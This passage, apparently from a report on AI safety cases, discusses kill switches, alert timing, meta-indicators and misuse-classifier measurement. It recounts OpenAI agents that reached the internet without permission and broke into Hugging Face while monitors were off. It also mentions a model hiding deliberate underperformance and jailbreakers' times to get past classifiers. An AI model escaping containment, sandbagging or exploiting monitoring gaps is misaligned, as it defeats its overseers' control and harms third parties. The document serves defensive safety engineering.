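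It helps to ask whether the reason for changing the threshold would have persuaded the same people a month before the breach. Someone who isn't responsible for the release date should approve the change, and the record should include the old threshold, the new one and the reading that prompted the change. Otherwise, a series of small adjustments can produce the same practical drift that the indicators are meant to catch.

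### Who can stop the system

The person on call should be able to stop the system alone, without asking whoever is responsible for its release. Restarting it should require a written decision by people who have seen the cause. An unnecessary pause wastes some hours of work, but the harm from pausing too late may be permanent. People will use the power to stop the system only if a wrong but honest decision does not count against them. None of the published frameworks that Carlucci and colleagues studied named anyone with this power.

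People also need a reliable way to stop a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system that OpenAI introduced for its research infrastructure in November 2026. Each research job receives an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with the central system whether the job may continue. Once a person or a monitor ends the job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system is also designed to stop model output if the system itself goes down. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, this protection already covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

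Raj reports that OpenAI also requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. If each safety case lists its claims, staff who discover that a claim is false could find all the running jobs that depend on it and stop them together.

### The time budget

The 35 seconds start only when somebody has decided to stop the job. A safety case has to account for the whole interval:

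detection + diagnosis + response < time from the failure to harm

Detection lasts from when a safeguard fails until a person notices the failure or a program flags it. Diagnosis lasts until people decide whether to restrict operation, which they can often do before they know the cause. Response lasts until the path to harm is closed.

For an indicator based on a count, detection time includes the wait for enough data, however fast staff act afterwards. Averages are also a poor basis for the time budget. If each of the three stages independently meets its time limit in 95% of cases, all three meet their limits in only about 86%.

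*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* develops a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write product code. The paper raises three timing challenges to what it calls the take-down claim: the time between detection and response, capability growth during the claim window, and code already in shipped products. Any company that relies on withdrawing an agent in time faces versions of all three.

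The delay between detection and response matters because the agent can keep working while staff decide what to do. If it submits 40 code changes an hour and they take six hours to decide, they have 240 more changes to check. They could avoid most of that extra checking by suspending the agent's permission to submit code as soon as the alert arrives and deciding on any other measures afterwards.

Capability growth is harder to notice. Suppose RobotCorp establishes in January that an escaped agent would need at least 30 hours to do serious damage, and relies on that figure for a year. During that year, the supplier updates the model and RobotCorp's engineers connect it to more tools. If the time needed halves every four months (an illustrative assumption), it falls below four hours by the end of the year. A six-hour response that left plenty of time in January becomes too slow in the tenth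 month, even though every drill still takes six hours. A claim about time to harm therefore needs an expiry date and a new test whenever the model or its tools change.

A model can change from day to day during training, so a yearly review would be of little use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misbehaviour across the steps of a training run, partly to help decide whether to continue.

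Stopping the agent does not affect code already running in customers' robots. For that path to harm, RobotCorp's response lasts until it has found and replaced the code, which might take weeks and requires a record of which code the agent wrote. If the company cannot do this faster, it can keep agent-written code in testing longer to allow more time to find problems before customers receive it.

### OpenAI's record in 2026

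The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an unusually well documented case of a budget that failed. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent in training reaches the internet without permission; an internal team notices such access in late May |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff open a security incident and then make repairs |
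| 8 July | Agents regain internet access, now during cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

If a safety case claimed that these agents could not reach the internet, the observation in late May already breached that claim, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI lost that time because it did not diagnose the breach. It says the leaders who handled the July incident were not aware of the significance of what the team had seen. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company conceded some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A written link from the observation to the claim, with a named person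 to call, might have helped more than another detector.

Detection also failed once the July evaluations began. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in those evaluations. The alert of 19 July came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face and three days after the company publicly disclosed it. By then there was nothing left to prevent there. According to Metz and Stone, the agents had done much of their work within 13 hours.

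OpenAI then expanded its monitoring and described the result in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October. When it replayed the recorded July activity, the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after containment first failed, and more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had broken into Hugging Face, NDTV Profit reports. The post also described a live case from September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

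These figures are relevant to several different claims, and they do not all point the same way.

| Claim | Replay of July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet | The original incident showed this was false | False again |
| Monitors flag such a failure quickly | Supported for a known incident | Supported by one live case |
| A person reviews the alert promptly | Not tested | Supported by one live case |
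| Staff stop the agents before outside harm | Not tested | Some support: a review began during the run, and OpenAI later paused training |
| Monitors catch unfamiliar misbehaviour | Not tested | Little support from a single case |

The replay is the weaker evidence, even though its 30-hour figure is reassuring, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. According to its account of the incident, OpenAI had also used hindsight during its August investigation to make a monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. If the new monitors benefited from that work, the replay resembles testing a filter on the examples used to train it. The replay also didn't require anyone to wake up, interpret the alert or decide to interrupt an expensive run.

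The September case is better evidence because the monitors were dealing with a live event, but it is only one success. A monitor that caught just 5% of such failures would have a 5% chance of catching the only one it faced, so the case alone does not rule out a very low detection rate. The published record would also omit any failures that nobody detected. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's post gives no numerical detection rates.

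OpenAI reported all of these results about itself, and nobody had published an independent validation of the replay. In their outside report of 26 August, METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' misaligned behaviour. They also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps, most of which the company says it has closed. But according to Diario TI, they tested the version in use up to 21 July, so their work cannot confirm how well the expanded system performs.

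In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flagged a concern, and allowed another 30 minutes for people to rule out a false alarm. By October, it was moving towards checking frontier training and internal coding at least every 30 minutes. If every stage works and takes its full time, the total is about an hour and a half, including the 35 seconds to stop the model, which is well within 30 hours.

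However, it fits only if somebody receives the alert. In October, false alarms still prevented OpenAI from paging people around the clock for all work. According to Diario TI, alerts from frontier training could page someone at any hour, alerts from other traffic could do so only during working hours, and paging was off for internal coding traffic. The July break-in began in evaluations, and the agents regained internet access on a Wednesday, so even under the October rules somebody would probably have seen an alert by Thursday morning. If a similar failure happened at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the alert could go unseen for 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, more than twice the time the replay left.

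An automatic pause would close that gap. In October, some critical alerts could already pause a job, but OpenAI was still working on a pause that would take effect if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. The central system introduced in November lets a monitor request a stop directly. A safety case could track how many critical alerts, at any hour, led to neither a dismissal nor a pause within 30 minutes, and the threshold should be zero.

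After the September breach, OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning and strengthened containment. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Restricting the operating context as well as repairing containment was sensible after the same claim had failed twice in one summer.

### The argument that a set of indicators is enough

OpenAI's difficulties in July were spread over observation, interpretation and action, so a list of good indicators would not have been sufficient. Ratiu and colleagues set out what else has to be true. Their argument, slightly condensed, looks like this:

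```
Goal: Indicators keep the safety case valid for the product's whole life

  1. Definition: the set of indicators is sufficient
       Lagging indicators capture every incident, loss and near miss
       Leading indicators warn early enough for people to react
       Every important part of the safety case has enough indicators
       Staff update the indicators when the case, system or setting changes

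  2. Collection and analysis: people learn of breaches and understand
     them in time
       Collection is dependable
       Each breach gets an analysis of its root cause
       Staff look for trends, and for links with other data

  3. Response: people act adequately on each breach
       They update the safety case and the indicators
       They restrict operation or change maintenance
       They update the system, including its training data
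```

All three branches have to hold. Excellent indicators will record a company's failures, but they give it little protection from those failures if there is a four-month backlog of analysis.

Ratiu and colleagues then list 11 possible defeaters of their own argument. Four concern how the indicators are defined. Three of these are about the gaps that any set of indicators leaves, and the fourth is that nobody can guarantee beforehand that leading indicators predict anything. Monitoring also costs money, which gives AI companies another reason to leave gaps. OpenAI put the computing needed for its expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

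Another four concern collection and analysis. Even a leading indicator may leave too little time to respond, and staff may not find the cause quickly or precisely enough. They may also miss connections between breaches, or collect too much other data for it to help them improve the indicators. The last three concern the response, which may come too late or not work. Revised indicators may be no better than the old ones, and restricting operation may not be enough to avoid a loss.

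Most of these defeaters are about things nobody can guarantee before launch. Reviewing the argument more carefully will not settle them, so the practical answer is to look for signs that they are coming true.

### Eight meta-indicators

Ratiu and colleagues propose meta-indicators, which test whether the other indicators work as intended. They describe their list of eight as an incomplete starting point.

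| | What the meta-indicator detects | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A loss occurs, but no lower-level indicator was in breach | The set gives no early warning |
| 2 | A higher-level indicator is in breach, but none below it | The lower levels need more indicators |
| 3 | The same indicator breaches again before staff have analysed the last breach | The team is saturated and must take immediate precautions |
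| 4 | Staff find no conclusive cause for a breach | The system needs better diagnostics |
| 5 | Lower-level breaches continue, and neither their pattern nor other data explains them | The analysis is missing a change or a weak indicator |
| 6 | A breach recurs after the response to it | The response did not work |
| 7 | Staff revise the indicators, but higher-level breaches still come as a surprise | The revised set predicts no better |
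| 8 | Breaches continue after staff restrict operation | The restrictions must be tighter, up to a complete stop |

The first is the most serious because harm occurred while the indicators showed no problem. Suppose a pupil is injured after following the school tutor's advice. All term the filter's miss rate was 3%, the tutor refused most of what got past the filter, and the test set matched the languages in use. Investigators find that the pupil had asked twenty questions over several days. Each was ordinary chemistry, and reviewers had correctly labelled each one as harmless, but together the answers amounted to dangerous instructions. Every indicator was accurate, but they all counted single requests, so stricter thresholds would not have helped. The company needs a new claim about whole conversations, with an indicator that reviewers can apply to a whole conversation at once.

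The second meta-indicator can show this before a loss occurs, because a higher-level breach may be a near miss. If the tutor gives usable answers to 2% of harmful requests while the filter and the refusal training both look normal, something is missing from the lower levels even though nobody has been hurt.

The third shows when analysis cannot keep up with breaches. If an indicator breaches every five days and each analysis takes eight, then after 40 days the team will have completed five analyses and have three breaches waiting. Each day a breach waits uses up part of the time budget.

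The events at OpenAI that summer would have triggered the sixth rule. Staff made repairs after 5 July, but by 8 July, three days before the break-in, agents had internet access again. If a safety case had set a threshold of zero for unauthorised internet access, the recurrence would have shown that the repairs had not restored the claim. The reasonable response was to stop the evaluations until somebody understood why access had returned. That is easy to see in hindsight, and the rule would have worked only if somebody had noticed the renewed access.

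All eight meta-indicators depend on data reaching the people who analyse it. Ratiu and colleagues chose not to challenge their claim that collection is dependable, because they considered it less uncertain than the others. That seems reasonable for a fleet of identical connected cars, but teams in an AI company often start new kinds of evaluation and training, and the July evaluations ran without the relevant monitors. An indicator that receives no data never breaches, so a dashboard should show "no data" in a different colour from "within threshold". The company can also count the hours that agents operate without monitoring, and regularly insert a harmless test event to check whether it produces an alert.

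Random checks can reveal what a monitor misses. The first layer of OpenAI's system is a lightweight detector that selects activity for closer review, and NDTV Profit reports that the company also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity the detector clears. If the next layer found three real problems in that sample, the estimate for all the cleared activity would be about 60. The true number could be higher, since the next layer also misses some problems. Frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip the first layer and go straight to the closer review.

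Leading indicators based on tests need to be checked against behaviour in production. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how a test will judge them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production. Such a test could help a company choose between two versions of a model, but a threshold on its absolute score would be unreliable because the same model behaves differently in the two settings.

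The evidence for meta-indicators is limited. Ratiu and colleagues left their validation to future work and gave no numerical thresholds or exposures for them. Some meta-indicators hardly need any, since one loss without warning is enough to justify an investigation. Others, such as the fourth, do need a threshold, because every large system will have a few breaches that nobody can explain. A company using it might set a limit of, say, one unexplained breach in every ten.

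A company could test all its meta-indicators on its own archive by replaying old incidents in date order and recording when each meta-indicator would first have given a warning. The archive should also include months without incidents, because a meta-indicator that warns before every incident is of little use if it also warns in all of those months.

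## A worked example: safeguards against misuse of a chat assistant

The chat assistant in this example and all its numbers are invented. It serves the general public, handles about 100 million exchanges a month (an exchange is one request and its answer), and is capable of helping someone cause serious harm. The top event is a user receiving seriously harmful help. The company's top claim is that this happens at most 600 times in 100 million exchanges, which would be far too often if the help concerned a biological weapon.

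The preventive measures are a classifier and refusal training. The classifier reads each request in the context of its conversation and blocks the harmful ones. Refusal training makes the assistant turn down most of the harmful requests that get through. The recovery measures are account review and rapid repair. In account review, staff check suspicious accounts and suspend some of them. In rapid repair, engineers fix the classifier when they learn of a gap.

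Recovery is possible only if causing the harm takes more than one harmful answer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, similarly assumes that people without expertise would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A suspension in the second week could then still stop most of the help.

| Safeguard | Claim | Evidence before release | Likely defeater | Indicator | Threshold | Exposure | Response |
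|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The assistant answers at most 10% of the harmful requests that reach it | Answered 24 of 300 test requests with the classifier off | Requests that get past the classifier are also harder to refuse | Planted requests answered with the classifier off | 30 | 300 planted requests, monthly and for each new version | Return to the previous version |
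| Classifier | It stops at least 90% of harmful requests | Stopped 1,900 of 2,000 unseen test requests | Users send kinds of request that the tests lack | (a) Misses in a random sample; (b) planted requests missed | (a) 1; (b) 30 | (a) 100,000 unflagged exchanges; (b) 300 planted requests | Restrict the affected feature and retrain |
| Account review | Staff review at least 95% of flagged accounts within 24 hours | 192 of 200 accounts on time in a drill | Nothing flagged the user, or the user opens a new account | Share of late reviews | 5% | All accounts flagged in a month | Suspend flagged accounts until staff catch up |
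| Rapid repair | Engineers close every confirmed gap within 10 days | Five practice repairs, the slowest in eight days | The gap needs a new design | Gaps open for longer than 10 days | 0 | Every confirmed gap | Switch off the affected feature |

Each threshold is the highest value allowed. The defeater for account review links the two sides of the bow tie. A user who gets past the classifier at the first attempt leaves no flag, so the same failure lets the harmful request through and hides the account from the reviewers.

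### Counting what the classifier misses

In the first month, reviewers confirm that 2,000 of the exchanges the classifier flagged contained harmful requests. To find out what it missed, they also read a random 0.1% of the unflagged traffic, or about 100,000 exchanges, and find one harmful request. Reading the sample takes about 830 hours at 30 seconds per exchange, roughly a month's work for five people.

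One miss in a sample of a thousandth of the traffic implies about 1,000 misses in all of it, so the classifier caught 2,000 of about 3,000 harmful requests, or 67%. But a single miss is weak evidence about a rate. The 95% range for the average number of misses in such a sample runs from 0.025 to 5.6. At an average of 0.025, there is a 2.5% chance of finding at least one miss, and at 5.6, there is a 2.5% chance of finding one or none.

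| | Misses expected in the sample | Misses in all traffic | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.025 | 25 | 99% |
| Estimate | 1 | 1,000 | 67% |
| High end | 5.6 | 5,600 | 26% |

The range of 26% to 99% neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the classifier stops 90%. The sample is more useful for the top claim, which depends on the number of requests that get through, not the share stopped. If the assistant answers 10% of what reaches it, 5,600 misses lead to about 560 top events, just within the limit of 600. Two misses in the sample would raise the upper end to about 7,200 misses and 720 top events, which exceeds the limit, so the threshold is one miss. A classifier that stopped 90% would breach this threshold in only about 2% of months. Even a sample with no misses would leave up to 370 top events possible, so the company could not use this method to confirm a much stricter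 limit.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) examines the same problem for social media companies, which must report how accurate their moderation is under EU law. Wei, Zufall and Jia built a simple keyword filter for 1.7 million news comments. Most of the comments were harmless, so the filter handled nearly 95% of them correctly even though it found only 33% of the toxic ones. For the invented assistant, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.997% of the time.

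Wei and colleagues aim to estimate the rate of misses to within 20%, with 95% probability. They need to observe about 96 misses to do this. If one exchange in 100,000 is a miss, reviewers would have to read 9.6 million exchanges a month, which would take about 80,000 hours.

They reduce the labelling by stratified sampling. A second model sorts the unflagged material by how suspicious it looks, people read more from the groups where they expect to learn most, and the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling. In their simulation this saved up to half the work, but 4.1% of the unflagged comments were toxic. The chat company has only 1,000 misses in 100 million unflagged exchanges, so the method would help it less. Suppose 800 of those misses are among the 100,000 most suspicious exchanges, and reviewers read half of these plus 50,000 of the rest. They would find about 400 misses in the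 suspicious group. This would show that the classifier catches at most about 71% of harmful requests, not the claimed 90%, and would give engineers 400 examples to learn from. But reviewers would probably find no misses in the 50,000 they read from the other 99.9 million exchanges, and by the rule of three those 99.9 million could still contain about 6,000. Misses in this group are the most worrying because neither model rates them as suspicious.

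### Adding planted requests

The company also plants 300 harmful test requests in the traffic. The classifier catches 285 of them, or 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. This estimate is far more precise than one from random sampling because it is based on 300 harmful requests, whereas reading 100,000 random exchanges turned up only one.

However, the 95% applies only to the kinds of request that staff thought to plant. The overall figure could still be 67% if the classifier catches 95% of familiar kinds and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and about 37% of harmful requests are unfamiliar. Planting more requests of the same kinds would make the 95% more precise but would not measure how many unfamiliar requests the classifier catches or how common they are.

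For years, airport X-ray systems have projected stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real luggage and recorded whether the security officer notices. At many airports, EU rules require officers who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examines one European airport where officers caught 88% of the planted items. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of the images. After correcting for how the images were chosen, the researchers found that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags.

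An airport officer who recognises planted images by their flaws can score well on tests using a skill that won't find a real gun. Planted requests can similarly overstate a classifier's performance if one team writes both the tests and the classifier's training examples. The company can reduce this problem by having outsiders write new requests every month and by reporting results for each kind of request separately, since an average over trays and bags would have hidden most of the airport's problem. Anthropic plans a related check, running its monitoring classifiers on traffic from its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find ways past its safeguards. These outsiders have a reason to succeed, so their requests should be more realistic than ones written by staff.

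### How reviewers' mistakes change the estimate

Everything so far assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful request and never mistake an innocent one for harmful. If they make mistakes, the effect depends on where they make them.

| Reviewers' performance | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% |
| Recognise 80% in both flagged and unflagged traffic | 2,500 | 1,250 | 67% |
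| Recognise 95% in flagged traffic and 50% in unflagged | 2,105 | 2,000 | 51% |
| The one miss in the sample was really innocent | 2,000 | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, the errors cancel out when the share caught is calculated, but the number of misses is still 25% higher. The third row is more realistic because reviewers expect to find harm in flagged traffic, whereas in the random sample they read tens of thousands of innocent exchanges for each harmful one. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that airport officers also detect fewer threats when threats are rare, which is one reason for planting images. The company can plant requests in the reviewers' sample for the same reason.

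The last row is awkward because one person's judgement of one exchange moves the estimate from 67% to 100%, and the lower end of its range to about 35%. If reviewers wrongly mark one innocent exchange in 100,000 as harmful, they will produce about one false miss every month.

There is a standard correction for both kinds of error, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of harmful cases recognised − false alarm rate)

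*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The paper estimates the grader's two error rates from examples that people have also labelled, and includes the uncertainty about those rates in the final range. False alarms push the measured rate up most when the true rate is low, so in the chat company's case nearly all the labelling effort should go into innocent exchanges.

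Even so, the correction is impractical for events this rare. To show that reviewers raise fewer than one false alarm in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 innocent exchanges with no false alarms, three times as many as it samples. An antibody survey had the same problem with a much more common condition. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) gives the survey's uncorrected result as 1.5% of people, with a range of 1.11% to 1.97%. The test had given false positives for three of 371 uninfected samples, so false positives could account for about half of that 1.5%. One method that included the test's errors gave a range of 0.20% to 3.50%.

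An easier option for the chat company is to have a second and third person check every miss it finds. There are so few that this takes only a few minutes, and it removes most false alarms. It does not catch harmful requests that the first reviewer did not flag.

Missed cases become a serious problem if a weak model replaces the human reviewers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model that graded conversations with customer service agents and detected only about 20% of the failure patterns. In one set of conversations it reported no failures, and the paper concludes that a count of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people check independently. When the grader does report failures, correcting for the missed ones multiplies the count by about five, along with any error in it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also finds that the correction becomes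 unstable when the grader is only slightly better than chance.

### A month with a breach

In the fifth month, the company lets users speak to the assistant, and a program transcribes their speech for the classifier. On day 6, reviewers find a harmful request in the random sample that the classifier missed, and on day 9 they find another. Two misses breach the threshold even though the reviewers have read only about 30,000 of the month's 100,000 exchanges, because reading the rest cannot lower the count.

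The company allows two days to confirm a breach. Two more reviewers agree that both requests, which were spoken, were harmful. Results on the planted tests look excellent, with 287 of 300 caught, but staff wrote the tests before the voice feature existed. Every test is typed, so the results don't measure how often spoken requests are caught.

Two cases could be a coincidence, so reviewers read 20,000 spoken exchanges and find six more misses. Voice accounts for about 10 million exchanges a month, which implies about 3,000 misses a month. The classifier is on course to stop 1,000 spoken harmful requests that month, so it catches about 25% of them. The range is about 13% to 48%, and even the top is well below 90%. This small sample is much more informative than the random one because it targets spoken exchanges.

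Staff then recalculate the top claim. Typed requests still account for about 1,000 misses, so the total is 4,000. If the assistant answers 10% of those, there will be about 400 top events, which is within the limit of 600. The product manager argues for leaving voice on while engineers retrain the classifier.

But the 10% also comes from typed requests. Staff record 300 spoken test requests and send them to the assistant with the classifier off, and it answers 75 of them, or 25%. At that rate, the 3,000 spoken misses would lead to 750 top events. The typed misses would lead to another 100, for a total of 850. The same change weakened both preventive measures, which is the likely defeater listed in the first row of the safeguards table.

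On day 11, the person on call switches voice off. By then, about 1,100 harmful spoken requests have got past the classifier, and around 275 users have probably received an answer. Reviewers know of only eight of the 1,100 requests, so account review can do very little until they have a better way to find the others.

The company considers a faster fix before it retrains anything. Anthropic describes setting its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 with a wide "safety margin", so that they also block many borderline requests that are probably harmless. The chat company tries this for voice, and its classifier now catches 276 of the 300 spoken test requests but also refuses 4% of ordinary spoken questions. That would be 400,000 needless refusals a month, so the company keeps voice off instead.

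Engineers finish retraining on day 21. The new classifier catches 279 of 300 fresh spoken requests, and the retrained assistant answers 22 of 300 with the classifier off. Staff run the new classifier over the stored spoken exchanges from days 1 to 11, which turns up most of the missed requests and gives reviewers a list of accounts to examine. Voice returns on day 23, at first for 5% of users.

The repair took 12 days from the breach, so it broke the 10-day limit too. This was not especially surprising. Anthropic reports that adjustments to its classifiers can often be made in one to ten days, but that more fundamental weaknesses may take weeks or months. The harm stopped on day 11 because somebody switched voice off, so the company rewrites that claim around the switch. It also replaces the claim about the classifier:

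```
Old claim
  The classifier stops at least 90% of harmful requests.

The revised claims are that (1) for each way of sending a request (typed or spoken), the classifier stops at least 90% of the planted requests; (2) at most 6,000 harmful requests get past the classifier in 100 million exchanges; and (3) within 48 hours of confirming a gap, staff close it or switch off the affected feature.

These claims lapse, and the company tests again, when
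  it adds a new way of sending requests,
  it replaces the classifier or the assistant, or
  outsiders report a method that works on most harmful topics.
```

The company can check Claim 2, although it looks weaker than the old 90% claim. The old claim covered all harmful requests, and no monthly sample of 100,000 exchanges could have confirmed it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case state what triggers a reassessment and the conditions under which the case no longer holds, and the final lines follow this recommendation. If the company had written those lines before release, staff would have had to test voice before offering it.

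### How Clymer and colleagues turn effort into risk

The invented case measures what gets past the safeguards in real traffic, whereas *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the attacker's effort. Its hypothetical developer wants to show that an assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year. The paper concentrates on novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need at least two weeks of work to have any chance of causing large-scale harm.

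The developer first hires testers to try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. It records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour, with partial credit for less detailed ones. The developer doesn't enforce account bans during the test because they would keep interrupting the testers. Instead, a separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the testers' results. The resulting curves of answers over time show how much the safeguards would delay a novice.

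Experts then estimate how many novices attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to keep trying, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a success does. The model that combines all this is called an uplift model, because it estimates how much the assistant adds to the risk that already exists. Its central step is simple. A novice who has had a given number of requests answered has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but reaches that point later with them:

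time with safeguards = time without safeguards + time spent getting past them

Risk falls because more people give up when a project takes longer. This simplified version uses invented figures. Twenty people a year make an attempt, anyone who persists for long enough has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $100 million of damage.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes a year | Harm added by the assistant |
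|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 400 | 4% | 0.04 | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 60% | 0.60 | $56 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 100 + 200 | 10% | 0.10 | $6 million |
| A way past the safeguards spreads | 100 + 50 | 40% | 0.40 | $36 million |

With a limit of $10 million a year, the company could release the guarded assistant but would have to act in the last situation. (Anyone implementing the published model should note that its printed formula for the risk without an assistant uses the success curve for an unguarded assistant. The surrounding text makes clear that it should be the curve for no assistant.)

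Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release. Testers get months instead of days, and may search the internet and black markets for methods others have found. Whenever they get faster at bypassing the safeguards, the developer recalculates the risk. The risk estimate is therefore an indicator, and its exposure is the testers' effort, so a month without serious testing provides little support for the claim.

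The developer must also act before the estimate crosses the limit. Clymer and colleagues allow one month, which they call arbitrary, and check it with a simulation. Novices begin their projects at random times, and on a chosen day a method that completely defeats the safeguards becomes public. Novices already partway through a project keep their progress and work faster from then on. In the published run, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a month is quick enough. The invented company's 11 days would also be quick enough, but only for harms that take as long to prepare as the simulated ones.

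The two approaches would catch different failures, so a company that can afford both should use both. Testers can discover a weakness before any user does, and their results don't depend on finding one harmful request among 100,000 exchanges. But if nobody had asked them to try voice, the estimate would have stayed at $6 million throughout the fifth month. Random sampling covers every feature, including those nobody thought to test, but it finds problems only after they have affected users.

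### The assumptions that carry the weight

The estimate is quite sensitive to how long people persist. If 20% of novices rather than 10% would continue for 300 days, the added harm rises from $6 million to $16 million and exceeds the limit, even though the safeguards haven't changed. Nobody has good data on how long people persist. The safety case's evidence for such figures is "expert assessment", and Clymer and colleagues describe the whole example as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

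The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, and the simulation assumes that a published method doesn't change it. This may be the weakest assumption, since news that an assistant's safeguards have failed could easily attract people who would otherwise never have tried. If attempts doubled to 40 after the method spread, the added harm would be about $76 million instead of $36 million, and the three-month delay would probably be shorter. The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, so it leaves out the harm an assistant would add by correcting a novice's mistakes or suggesting a more damaging plan.

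The testers need to be at least as skilled, well equipped and motivated as the novices they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues propose paying testers bonuses for success, making sure they hold no shares in the company, and replacing those who lose interest. Real results suggest that skilled testers may need less time than the model requires. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on earlier classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, or a little over six working days. This is far less than the 200 days in the example above, so most of the delay would have to come from bans, repairs and a novice's lack of skill. Anthropic also found that the successful methods usually produced less detailed answers, which would slow a novice further.

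Repairs may be slower than the safety case assumes. Its hypothetical developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours to block any new method of misuse it has found, and the testers work against a system updated at least as often. If a company took up to ten days to make repairs, the same method would work for longer, and the test would overstate how much time novices lose to the safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues' argument also depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in use. They support this partly by citing research from 2024 to argue that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would need newer evidence, because GPT-6 Astra was able to hide deliberate underperformance.

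They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, because a ban or a repair would come too late. They leave such cases to future work. Anthropic also provisionally excluded short interactions from its main analysis, and acknowledges that its protection against them is lower.

Both documents came out in May 2025, but Anthropic declined to estimate the risk in numbers. It said that confident quantitative statements about catastrophic harm by this route were not feasible, and argued instead that it had put "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely paths. That is a fair description of the evidence, and the $6 million figure above is no more reliable than the guesses behind it. A developer that prefers the qualitative argument could still set a minimum number of hours that skilled testers must need to get past the safeguards,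 and use the uplift model to see how much the estimated risk depends on that minimum.
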